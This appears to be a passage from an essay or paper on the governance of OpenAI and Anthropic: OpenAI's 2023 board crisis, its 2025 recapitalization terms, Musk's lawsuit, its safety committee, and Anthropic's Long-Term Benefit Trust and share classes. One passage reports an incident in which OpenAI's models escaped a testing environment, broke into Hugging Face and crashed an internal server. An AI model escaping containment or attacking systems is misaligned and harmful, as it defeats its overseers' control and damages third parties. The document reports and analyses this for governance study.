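In practice, if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building the same technology at a conventional company with no duty to put humanity first. Destroying OpenAI could have served the mission only if it had slowed the dangerous work or moved it somewhere safer, and within a weekend neither looked likely. The directors might have had a better chance if they had explained themselves, since few employees would take a large loss without being told why.

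Altman returned after five days, under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a technology executive. Of the four directors who had fired him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) say they think the episode hurt both investors and the mission. They add that the researchers who seemed most safety-minded eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

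Accounts still differ on why the directors dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter write that the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. According to that summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

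Evidence from Musk's lawsuit mostly supports the explanation about trust. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who voted to dismiss Altman and regretted it within days, testified in an October 2025 deposition about a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Helen Toner, another of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

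These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A part-time board overseeing a dangerous technology has to rely on what managers tell it, so directors who stop believing the chief executive can no longer do their job, even if no particular product worries them. The dismissal would then be a reasonable use of the duty, though badly prepared. But the duty bound only the directors, and everyone whose cooperation they needed was free to leave.

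### The attorneys general's terms

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control. It needed to avoid a fight with Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where it has its headquarters. Jennings opened a review that October. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations later petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

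By the time of that reply, OpenAI had already conceded the main point and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In late October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization in exchange for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's version of the list, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's.

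The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company's equity, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. The Foundation also holds a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, so Microsoft cannot appoint any despite its larger stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent and still control the board.

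The memorandum gives the Foundation the exclusive power to appoint directors. It also gives the Foundation power to remove them, but does not describe that power as exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director, although only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors. Fundraising usually weakens existing owners' control, but these vetoes protect the Foundation's, and OpenAI can sell any number of non-voting shares without weakening it. The Foundation's board may still give up the Class N stock. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney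 general cannot veto either step under the memorandum, but would have time to go to court.

Most of the safety terms depend on the rule that, on "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On other issues, they have the ordinary balancing duty of directors of a public benefit corporation.

Suppose OpenAI's board had to decide whether to delay the drug-design model from the earlier example. Unlike the directors of a standard public benefit corporation, its directors could not consider the $5 billion cost to shareholders. They could still consider the patients waiting for new drugs, since those patients are part of humanity.

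A determined director could probably still take money into account. She could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pay for safety research or, as Anthropic's founders believe of their own company, that it can lead on safety only if it also leads in sales. The rule stops directors from openly sacrificing safety for the share price, but they can still believe that the company's success is good for the world.

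The rule's scope is also unclear. The release date of a powerful model is plainly a safety issue, unlike the price of a subscription, but a contract with the Pentagon or the budget for safety staff might or might not count as one. Bracy notes that the company's articles of incorporation do not define the phrase.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when the release would be allowed under the risk thresholds that the company writes for itself in its Preparedness Framework. A contract with the company gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over safety matters. California's attorney general was to receive that contract, but OpenAI has not published it.

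The committee's power is clearest over releases. Its remit also covers model development, so it could probably object to a training run or a risky test, but the memorandum is less explicit about whether it can stop one. A model can do damage before release, as OpenAI found out in 2026.

The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all of that board's meetings and must receive the same information as its members. The first chair under these terms is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The other Foundation directors may serve on both boards, and must take annual training on the duties they owe to each. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, although the company's board decides who counts as independent.

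The company must also publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission and give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### What the old duty covered

Not For Private Gain's May 2025 letter listed what the public stood to lose from a standard conversion. The October terms preserved some of what it listed, as the table shows.

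| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of those running the company | Mission ahead of profit in every decision | Mission alone on safety and security, a balancing duty on everything else |
| The nonprofit's control | Full management of the company | Power to choose directors, veto some major changes and halt releases |
| Investors' profits | Capped, with profits above the cap going to the nonprofit | No cap |
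| AGI, once built | Belongs to the nonprofit | No such promise in the attorneys general's terms |
| Helping a safer project that is close to AGI | Promised in the OpenAI Charter | Still promised in the Charter |

The new wording is arguably stricter on safety, because the old agreement ranked the mission above profit and the new rule bars considering shareholders' profit at all. The duty shrank most in decisions that affect the public but don't obviously involve safety, such as who gets access to a model and who receives the wealth it creates.

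The nonprofit also went from managing the company to choosing the people who manage it. If the company's directors neglect the mission in a decision that calls for balancing, the Foundation can replace them, but the new directors will owe the same balancing duty and may feel bound to make the same choice. The letter raised this problem before the October terms, and it remains except on safety questions.

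After the deal was done, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. That seems fair, because OpenAI's first plan would have left humanity with little more than the balancing duty, and public officials obtained much more than a shareholder's lawsuit could have.

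### Who can take OpenAI to court

A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue its directors, because a duty to the whole public would otherwise let anyone sue. The state's attorney general acts for them instead. The Delaware Department of Justice states that its attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general has similar powers over out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

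The main legal advantage of a charity over a standalone public benefit corporation is that an attorney general can enforce its mission without owning shares or having lost money. But Not For Private Gain's 2025 letter explained that attorneys general have no direct authority over a public benefit corporation's board that prefers profit, though they can hold the nonprofit's directors to the mission. If OpenAI's company directors ignored a safety warning, an attorney general would normally have to argue that the Foundation's directors had failed to stop them.

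The California memorandum narrows that gap. It is an agreement between Attorney General Bonta and the nonprofit that neither side can end alone, and it sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta could therefore sue over a specific broken promise, such as a missing annual report, without proving that directors had breached their duty to humanity.

He might choose not to, because attorneys general are elected politicians with limited budgets and OpenAI is an important employer in California. The memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there.

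Some private parties can enforce a charitable trust, which is property that someone must use for a particular charitable purpose. Until 1964, only the attorney general could do so in California. That year, the state's supreme court allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees, partly because it saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone. In 2005, a California appeal court let a donor sue a university foundation that had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and then failed to hire anyone qualified. A donor to OpenAI could try the same argument, as Elon Musk did.

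### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, a co-founder, gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for its rent. He left the board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had accepted his gifts for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for private gain. He added Microsoft as a defendant, alleging that it had helped them.

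Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring immediately. Fortune (2025) reported that she thought the whole case depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. In January 2026 she ruled that Musk, as a donor, could sue to enforce such a trust, and that the dispute should go to trial. OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

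Both sides had awkward evidence to explain. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that if the company became a for-profit "b-corp" three months after promising to remain a nonprofit, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. But Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as its "cash cow". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk did not reply to either. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

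The last three facts mattered most because Musk had three years to sue. Any claim based on what he knew, or should have known, before August 2021 was too late.

Two claims reached the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline to sue on both. The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

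The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the lawsuit "an after-the-fact contrivance" and an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that the only question was when the defendants had stolen the charity. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* adds that he had sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal from the board. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge suggested that Musk's appeal would be difficult.

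No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders breached a charitable trust when they moved its staff and technology into a capped-profit company. But the verdict suggests that donors are poorly placed to protect a charity that changes gradually. OpenAI created the subsidiary in 2019, took larger and larger investments until 2023, and dropped the profit cap in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may look paranoid, but waiting to see where the changes lead may make the suit too late. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case. Bonta reserved his rights in the memorandum, but he would find it awkward to attack a restructuring he agreed to.

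### The first year under the new terms

The trial also produced the best evidence that the safety committee has an effect. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but noted that the public does not know which models the committee delayed, or why. These delays show that the committee has real influence, at least when they are short enough for the company to tolerate.

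The committee's role in the most serious incident of the year is much less clear. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in its testing environment had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed its tests on July 7, three days after the models crashed an internal server, and did not realise until a week later that its own models had carried out the attack.

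These were all safety decisions in the ordinary sense, but employees seem to have made them without the board. The mission-only rule binds the company's directors and the committee, so it has little effect on decisions that never reach them. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but it has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

The committee also seems short of staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may only have been describing the division of work clumsily. The description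 is still odd, because the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. His appointment suggests that OpenAI was not looking for a compliant director.

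Christiano serves only on the Foundation's board, so his appointment appears to have met the one-year deadline. The California memorandum is slightly ambiguous because "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's summary has no such wording, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the first year, accepts that he counts.

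The review's larger criticism is that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Christiano and Kolter, do not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation could replace the company's board if it neglected the mission, but nine of the directors making that decision would be judging themselves. The other two could not outvote them, though they could ask questions, insist that the minutes record their dissent, or resign publicly. The overlap's one benefit is that the Foundation's directors know what is happening inside the company, but Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings shows that a director can have that knowledge without sitting on both boards.

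The review also alleges conflicts of interest. It points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes, and to OpenAI's partnership with Sierra, Taylor's own company. Some of its other criticisms overstate what the memorandum requires. The review says that the Foundation must properly staff the safety committee, but the memorandum only obliges the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably requests. If the Foundation has asked for little, the company may have complied fully even if the committee has no staff.

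Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the resources for the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. The other four, including the first annual report, were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The many presumptions reflect how little outsiders can see, since neither the committee's contract with the company nor the agreement on resources is public.

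In its public replies, OpenAI has mostly discussed its resources and intentions. During the lawsuit it described the Foundation as "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever", which is true of the Foundation's wealth, as its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised new safeguards and asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including independent audits. It did not address the overlap between the boards in either reply.

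The next test will be a stock-market listing. OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork by July 2026 and reportedly planned to go public in 2027 or sooner. Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock-market regulator, to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. Their coalition had pressed California to intervene in the restructuring, and they report that the state attorney general's office has confirmed it is still investigating OpenAI.

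Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would still choose the board through its Class N stock. But the Foundation's wealth, nearly all of which is in OpenAI shares, would then have a daily market price. The committee might have to consider halting a release when doing so could reduce that wealth by $20 billion. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, but the Foundation is one of the largest shareholders. Its directors could easily persuade themselves that it needs the money to help humanity.

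## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has the power to choose most of the company's directors. The Trust does not answer to investors, and neither does the OpenAI Foundation. Unlike the Foundation, the Trust has no large shareholding to protect, but it also has no power to halt a release.

Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the trust has had to share control with the founders. It can fill three of the seven board seats by itself, but it needs the consent of a board committee that includes a founder to fill a fourth. That is enough to keep outside investors from taking over the company, but the trust could still lose a dispute with the founders.

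### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can enforce it. If a grandmother leaves her house to a trustee for her grandchildren, they can go to court if he neglects it. Courts traditionally refused to recognise most private trusts without beneficiaries, because nobody could hold the trustee to account. A Delaware statute allows such trusts, known as purpose trusts, to serve a stated aim instead. The trust's founding document can name the people who may enforce it.

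Three lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the firm Wilson Sonsini, explained it in 2023 for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This duty is close to the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman could argue that closing the company might serve their charity's mission. Anthropic's trustees would have trouble making that argument because their purpose includes a business that makes money, though they could still support a long and expensive delay.

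The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough, but members of the public cannot. The Delaware statute covers noncharitable purposes, so no attorney general represents humanity here, as one does at OpenAI. The people who can sue the trustees are therefore mostly people who might lose money because of the trustees' decisions.

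That is probably less of a problem than it sounds, because a plaintiff could only insist that the trustees follow the trust's terms, and a trustee who honestly favours caution would be following them. But the arrangement does little about trustees who become lazy or too friendly with management. The company would be unlikely to sue them for that. Shareholders could, but few would pay for a lawsuit that might reduce the company's profits if it succeeded. Employees worried about safety might be an exception, if together they owned enough shares.

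Trustees have no financial stake because a trustee with $10 million in Anthropic shares would have a personal reason to oppose a delay. The company describes the arrangements as "designed to minimize" the trustees' exposure to its financial performance, according to listing documents quoted in the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The trust's share pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it. But the trustees also lose no money if they neglect the job, so the company depends on their conscience and reputations.

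Anthropic picked the first trustees, and sitting trustees choose their successors, much as a nonprofit hospital's board does. Under the 2023 terms, they had to consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus has the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, with advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Notice and consultation let the company argue against a candidate without giving it a veto. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

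### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has divided votes and profits among five classes of shares. Three of them carry votes but no profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which also elects the other directors | None |
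| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic (2026) announced that its share offering had closed on November 20. The company planned in its prospectus to issue the founders' Class F share just before the closing. If every public shareholder voted for a resolution to stop selling AI to the Pentagon and the founders voted against it, the resolution would fail by 50.1 to 49.9 percent. Issuing more Class A shares would not change that result. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but they would keep their majority after doing so. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,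 Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and could give away 98 percent of them and still have a say over the Class F vote.

Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders in the holding company can control the share, because a majority of them decides how it votes. The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. That is unlikely with seven members, but if one left, the other six could divide three against three. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With three founders left, the share would remain, and two of them could direct most of the general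 vote.

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, by Zinner's figures for the period just after the offering. Together they own more than a quarter of the company, but they cannot vote on its directors because they hold Class N shares. These shares generally become ordinary Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Zinner adds that several of these partners also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, under contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing. Those contracts could give a supplier influence that its shares do not, though Zinner does not suggest that any supplier has used them to gain influence.

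Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. A separate class that elects most of the board is rarer, but a family trust uses one to do so at the New York Times Company. That family also owns a valuable stake in the company, whereas Anthropic's trustees have only the vote.

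### Who controls the seven seats

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board before the listing, drawing on the charter in force that October. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats.

After the listing, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, according to the Associated Press, and the general vote elects another three. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote and so decide it, which means investors have lost the one seat they used to fill. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control that committee, according to the same report. The prospectus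 counts this seat among those the trust elects, so Anthropic can describe the trust as choosing a majority of the board.

The trust and the founders can each replace their own three directors, so each side needs the seventh director to reach the four votes that make a majority on a full board. Neither side can easily remove that director, because the trust would need the committee's consent and the founders cannot use the general vote to do it.

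Suppose the trustees want to delay the drug-design model from the earlier examples and the founders want to release it. The trustees cannot order a delay, but they can try to persuade the directors they elected and replace up to three who refuse to listen. If the founders' three directors all vote for the release, the seventh director decides. A seventh director who favours the delay can vote for it without fear of dismissal by the founders. If the seventh director favours the release, the trustees cannot get the delay unless the committee agrees to a replacement. The outcome depends heavily on who holds that seat when the dispute begins.

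The same four votes could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the founders could not then elect a new majority to bring him back. On paper this is a strong power, much like the one OpenAI's nonprofit directors had in 2023. Anthropic's directors would face similar practical problems if staff threatened to leave with their chief executive, and employees may now have a formal vote that could be used against the trust.

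A vacancy in the seventh seat would favour the founders. With three directors on each side, votes could tie. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the company kept that rule when it listed, the committee could refuse every nominee for the seventh seat and leave Amodei with the deciding vote. A vacancy among the trust's other three seats would also weaken the trust, but the trustees could fill it without anyone else's approval.

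The trust's control over board elections allows a founder to sit on the nominating committee, which limits that control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but exempts a company in which one holder or group controls the election of directors. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Boards usually appoint their committees by majority vote, so a seventh director who sided with the trust might be able to help change the committee's membership, unless the charter or the founders' agreement prevents it.

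Outside investors have a much weaker position than either the trust or the founders. Someone could buy every Class A share and still be unable to elect a single director, as long as four founders agreed on how to vote. Once the founders' share disappears, Class A shareholders will control the general vote, but KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. An investor could therefore need several annual elections to replace the directors chosen by that vote. The trustees would still choose the rest, because the trust's share has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic while their share lasts, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left.

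### What became of the failsafe

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on one with the company's directors. And a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The designers called this last route a failsafe that protected shareholders from the trustees, and said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

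The second route should have closed by February 2026, because Zinner reports that the trust has held its rights to four seats since then. It is harder to establish what has happened to the failsafe. Fried and Reiter write that a supermajority of shareholders can end the trust. That fits the 2023 design and the company's charter as of 2024, when the online analysis *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* found that the charter set out the voting thresholds for changing the trust.

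But loops found no clause in the charter of autumn 2026 that would let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The failsafe may still have existed in the trust's founding agreement. That agreement was still secret at the time, but loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

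Delaware law makes that a sensible guess. Holders of a class of shares normally get a separate vote on any charter amendment that harms the special rights of that class. The trust is the only holder of Class T, so it could block an ordinary amendment that took away its right to elect directors, even if the founders and every other shareholder supported the change. Overruling the trustees would therefore require a power written for that purpose, and the trust's founding agreement is an obvious place to put one.

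Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its listing documents on October 26, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Two days later, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the failsafe survived the listing, but control of it passed to the founders and employees. Public investors can no longer use the failsafe against the founders' wishes, because the founders hold most of the general vote, and the founders cannot use it without the employees.

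That would explain the unusual Class E shares. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic says only that employees will vote on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a month earlier that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a rival lose them. A researcher who resigned in protest and joined a competitor would therefore have no say in whether the trust survived.

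How well this protects the trustees depends partly on how large a majority of employees the agreements require. A simple majority might be easy to find during a crisis. Even a 90 percent requirement might not have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023, since slightly more than 90 percent of the staff signed the letter against them. The employees' vote would be a better safeguard if the founders wanted to remove the trust quietly, for commercial reasons that the staff did not share.

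Anthropic would remain a public benefit corporation if the trust ended. KSL reports that the company has planned for the possibility that the trust's share might go away or pass to someone not bound by the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions and would owe the same balancing duty, but the people choosing them might not care whether they took that duty seriously.

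Publishing the agreements met one of loops's main requests. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had complained that the trust's terms were undisclosed. A voting agreement mentioned in the earlier charter may still be private. The trust seemed to be a party to it, and loops thought it might restrict the trust's choice of directors. Rijo's list of the filed documents includes a stockholders' agreement but no voting agreement. Companies usually end such agreements when they go public, so this one may no longer matter.

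The published agreements also contain only the rules. They don't show what information the trustees have requested, what the company has refused to give them, or why the trustees chose one director over another.

### A slow start

The trust began in 2023 with the right to elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three, either with time or as the company raised money. According to the charter text quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one milestone would be met when the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. A reader commented there that the total had reached $13.7 billion by November 2024.

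The trust took much longer to put a majority in place. Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, in February 2026. Anthropic did not announce Liddell as the trust's choice, but loops inferred by elimination that he was. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees their first majority, with four of the seven seats.

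That majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by October 7. Three of the six remaining directors were the trust's appointees, so Amodei could have broken any tie. In the trust's first three years, its chosen directors held most of the occupied seats for little more than a month. The trust's right to elect directors has no effect unless it is used, though the trust may simply have had trouble finding good candidates, since directors need to understand the business without having ties to a customer or a competitor.

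The trust has also had difficulty keeping its own seats full. Two of the first five trustees left within a year: Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, in December 2023, and Paul Christiano in April 2024. The trust had not replaced either of them by that June. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

Only one of the original five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has a background in law and international affairs and had co-led a California working group on advanced AI, joined in January 2026 but was no longer a trustee by October. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. The most recent appointment, reported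 in October, was the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026). One of the five positions was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

A majority of the four trustees is three, so two could block a new appointment. Frequent turnover also makes it harder for trustees to learn enough about a complicated company to challenge its managers. But turnover has reduced one early worry about their independence, because most of the trustees Anthropic originally chose have left.

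### How far the trust's influence reaches

The main reason to take the trust seriously is that it chooses directors. Investors cannot vote out a director whom the trust elected, and a director who wants another term has to satisfy trustees, who gain nothing from a higher share price. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, so people chosen by the trust do the board's most specialised work on safety. The trust therefore has a real effect on the company, though outsiders cannot tell how forcefully the committee acts.

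Anthropic claimed more than this in 2023, when it wrote that the trust "can ensure" that leaders have an incentive to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being ahead of competitors above all else. "Ensure" is too strong, because the trust controls three seats outright. The trust can make caution safer for the directors it elects, but it has no direct say over the chief executive's pay or a manager's promotion.

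The trustees may also lack the right expertise. The prospectus describes a body with knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The present trustees are distinguished, but unlike Christiano, none is known mainly for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees still have useful general experience. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, which has to resist short-term pressure, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, advises the government on national security through the scientific group JASON. Such people may be very good at noticing an evasive answer from a manager, but they would have to rely on others to explain whether a particular test result was alarming.

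The trustees depend on the company for information. The 2023 agreement gave them a broad right to request any information or resources they reasonably needed. Anthropic could refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information, or when the expense was clearly unreasonable and far greater than any benefit. Those exceptions seem fairly narrow. The company would struggle to justify withholding a summary of tests in which the drug-design model had given advice about a virus, but the trustees would have to know about the tests before they could ask. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee is allowed to attend that company's board meetings, and so has less need to guess what to ask for.

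The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. In the pre-listing charter, according to loops, these included transfers of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. In the cases loops describes, the trust had only a right to notice and would have had to act through its directors to stop anything, although Bilanz describes it as able to block important decisions. Notice could still be valuable because, if Anthropic planned to hand its best model to another company, the trustees would have time to ask questions and perhaps change a director before the deal was done.

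An ordinary product release might not trigger the notice. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose directors, who supervise managers, who supervise the people training and testing the models. Stavros Gadinis made the same point to the Associated Press, adding that trustees who disagreed with management would have to replace directors, and might not manage to replace most of the board.

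Replacing directors is a reasonable way to correct a company that has been getting less careful for a year, but a poor way to stop a release planned for next Tuesday. The trustees would have to hear about the plan, understand the danger, agree among themselves and find new directors willing to step into the dispute. Even then, the seventh director might vote for the release. At OpenAI, the safety committee can halt a release directly.

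## Do mission guardians do too little or too much?

A mission guardian is a person or body, not chosen by investors, with power to override them for the sake of a company's mission. The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees are examples. Some critics expect guardians to give way to investors whenever a lot of money is at stake. Others worry that guardians will start fights that damage both the company and the mission. The few cases so far suggest that both problems can arise when a guardian has the legal power to make a decision but lacks the money and staff to carry it out.

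An independent director differs from a mission guardian because shareholders usually elect her and can vote her out. A controlling founder can override other investors, but he usually loses some of his own money when he does. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield controlled the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's until 2000, so they shared the loss whenever they gave up profit for a cause, whereas a guardian without shares loses no money. Regulators can also override investors, but their powers come from laws that cover a whole industry. A guardian restrains only one company, and Fried and Reiter expect unguarded competitors to rush into any profitable business that company turns down.

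### The case that guardians do too little

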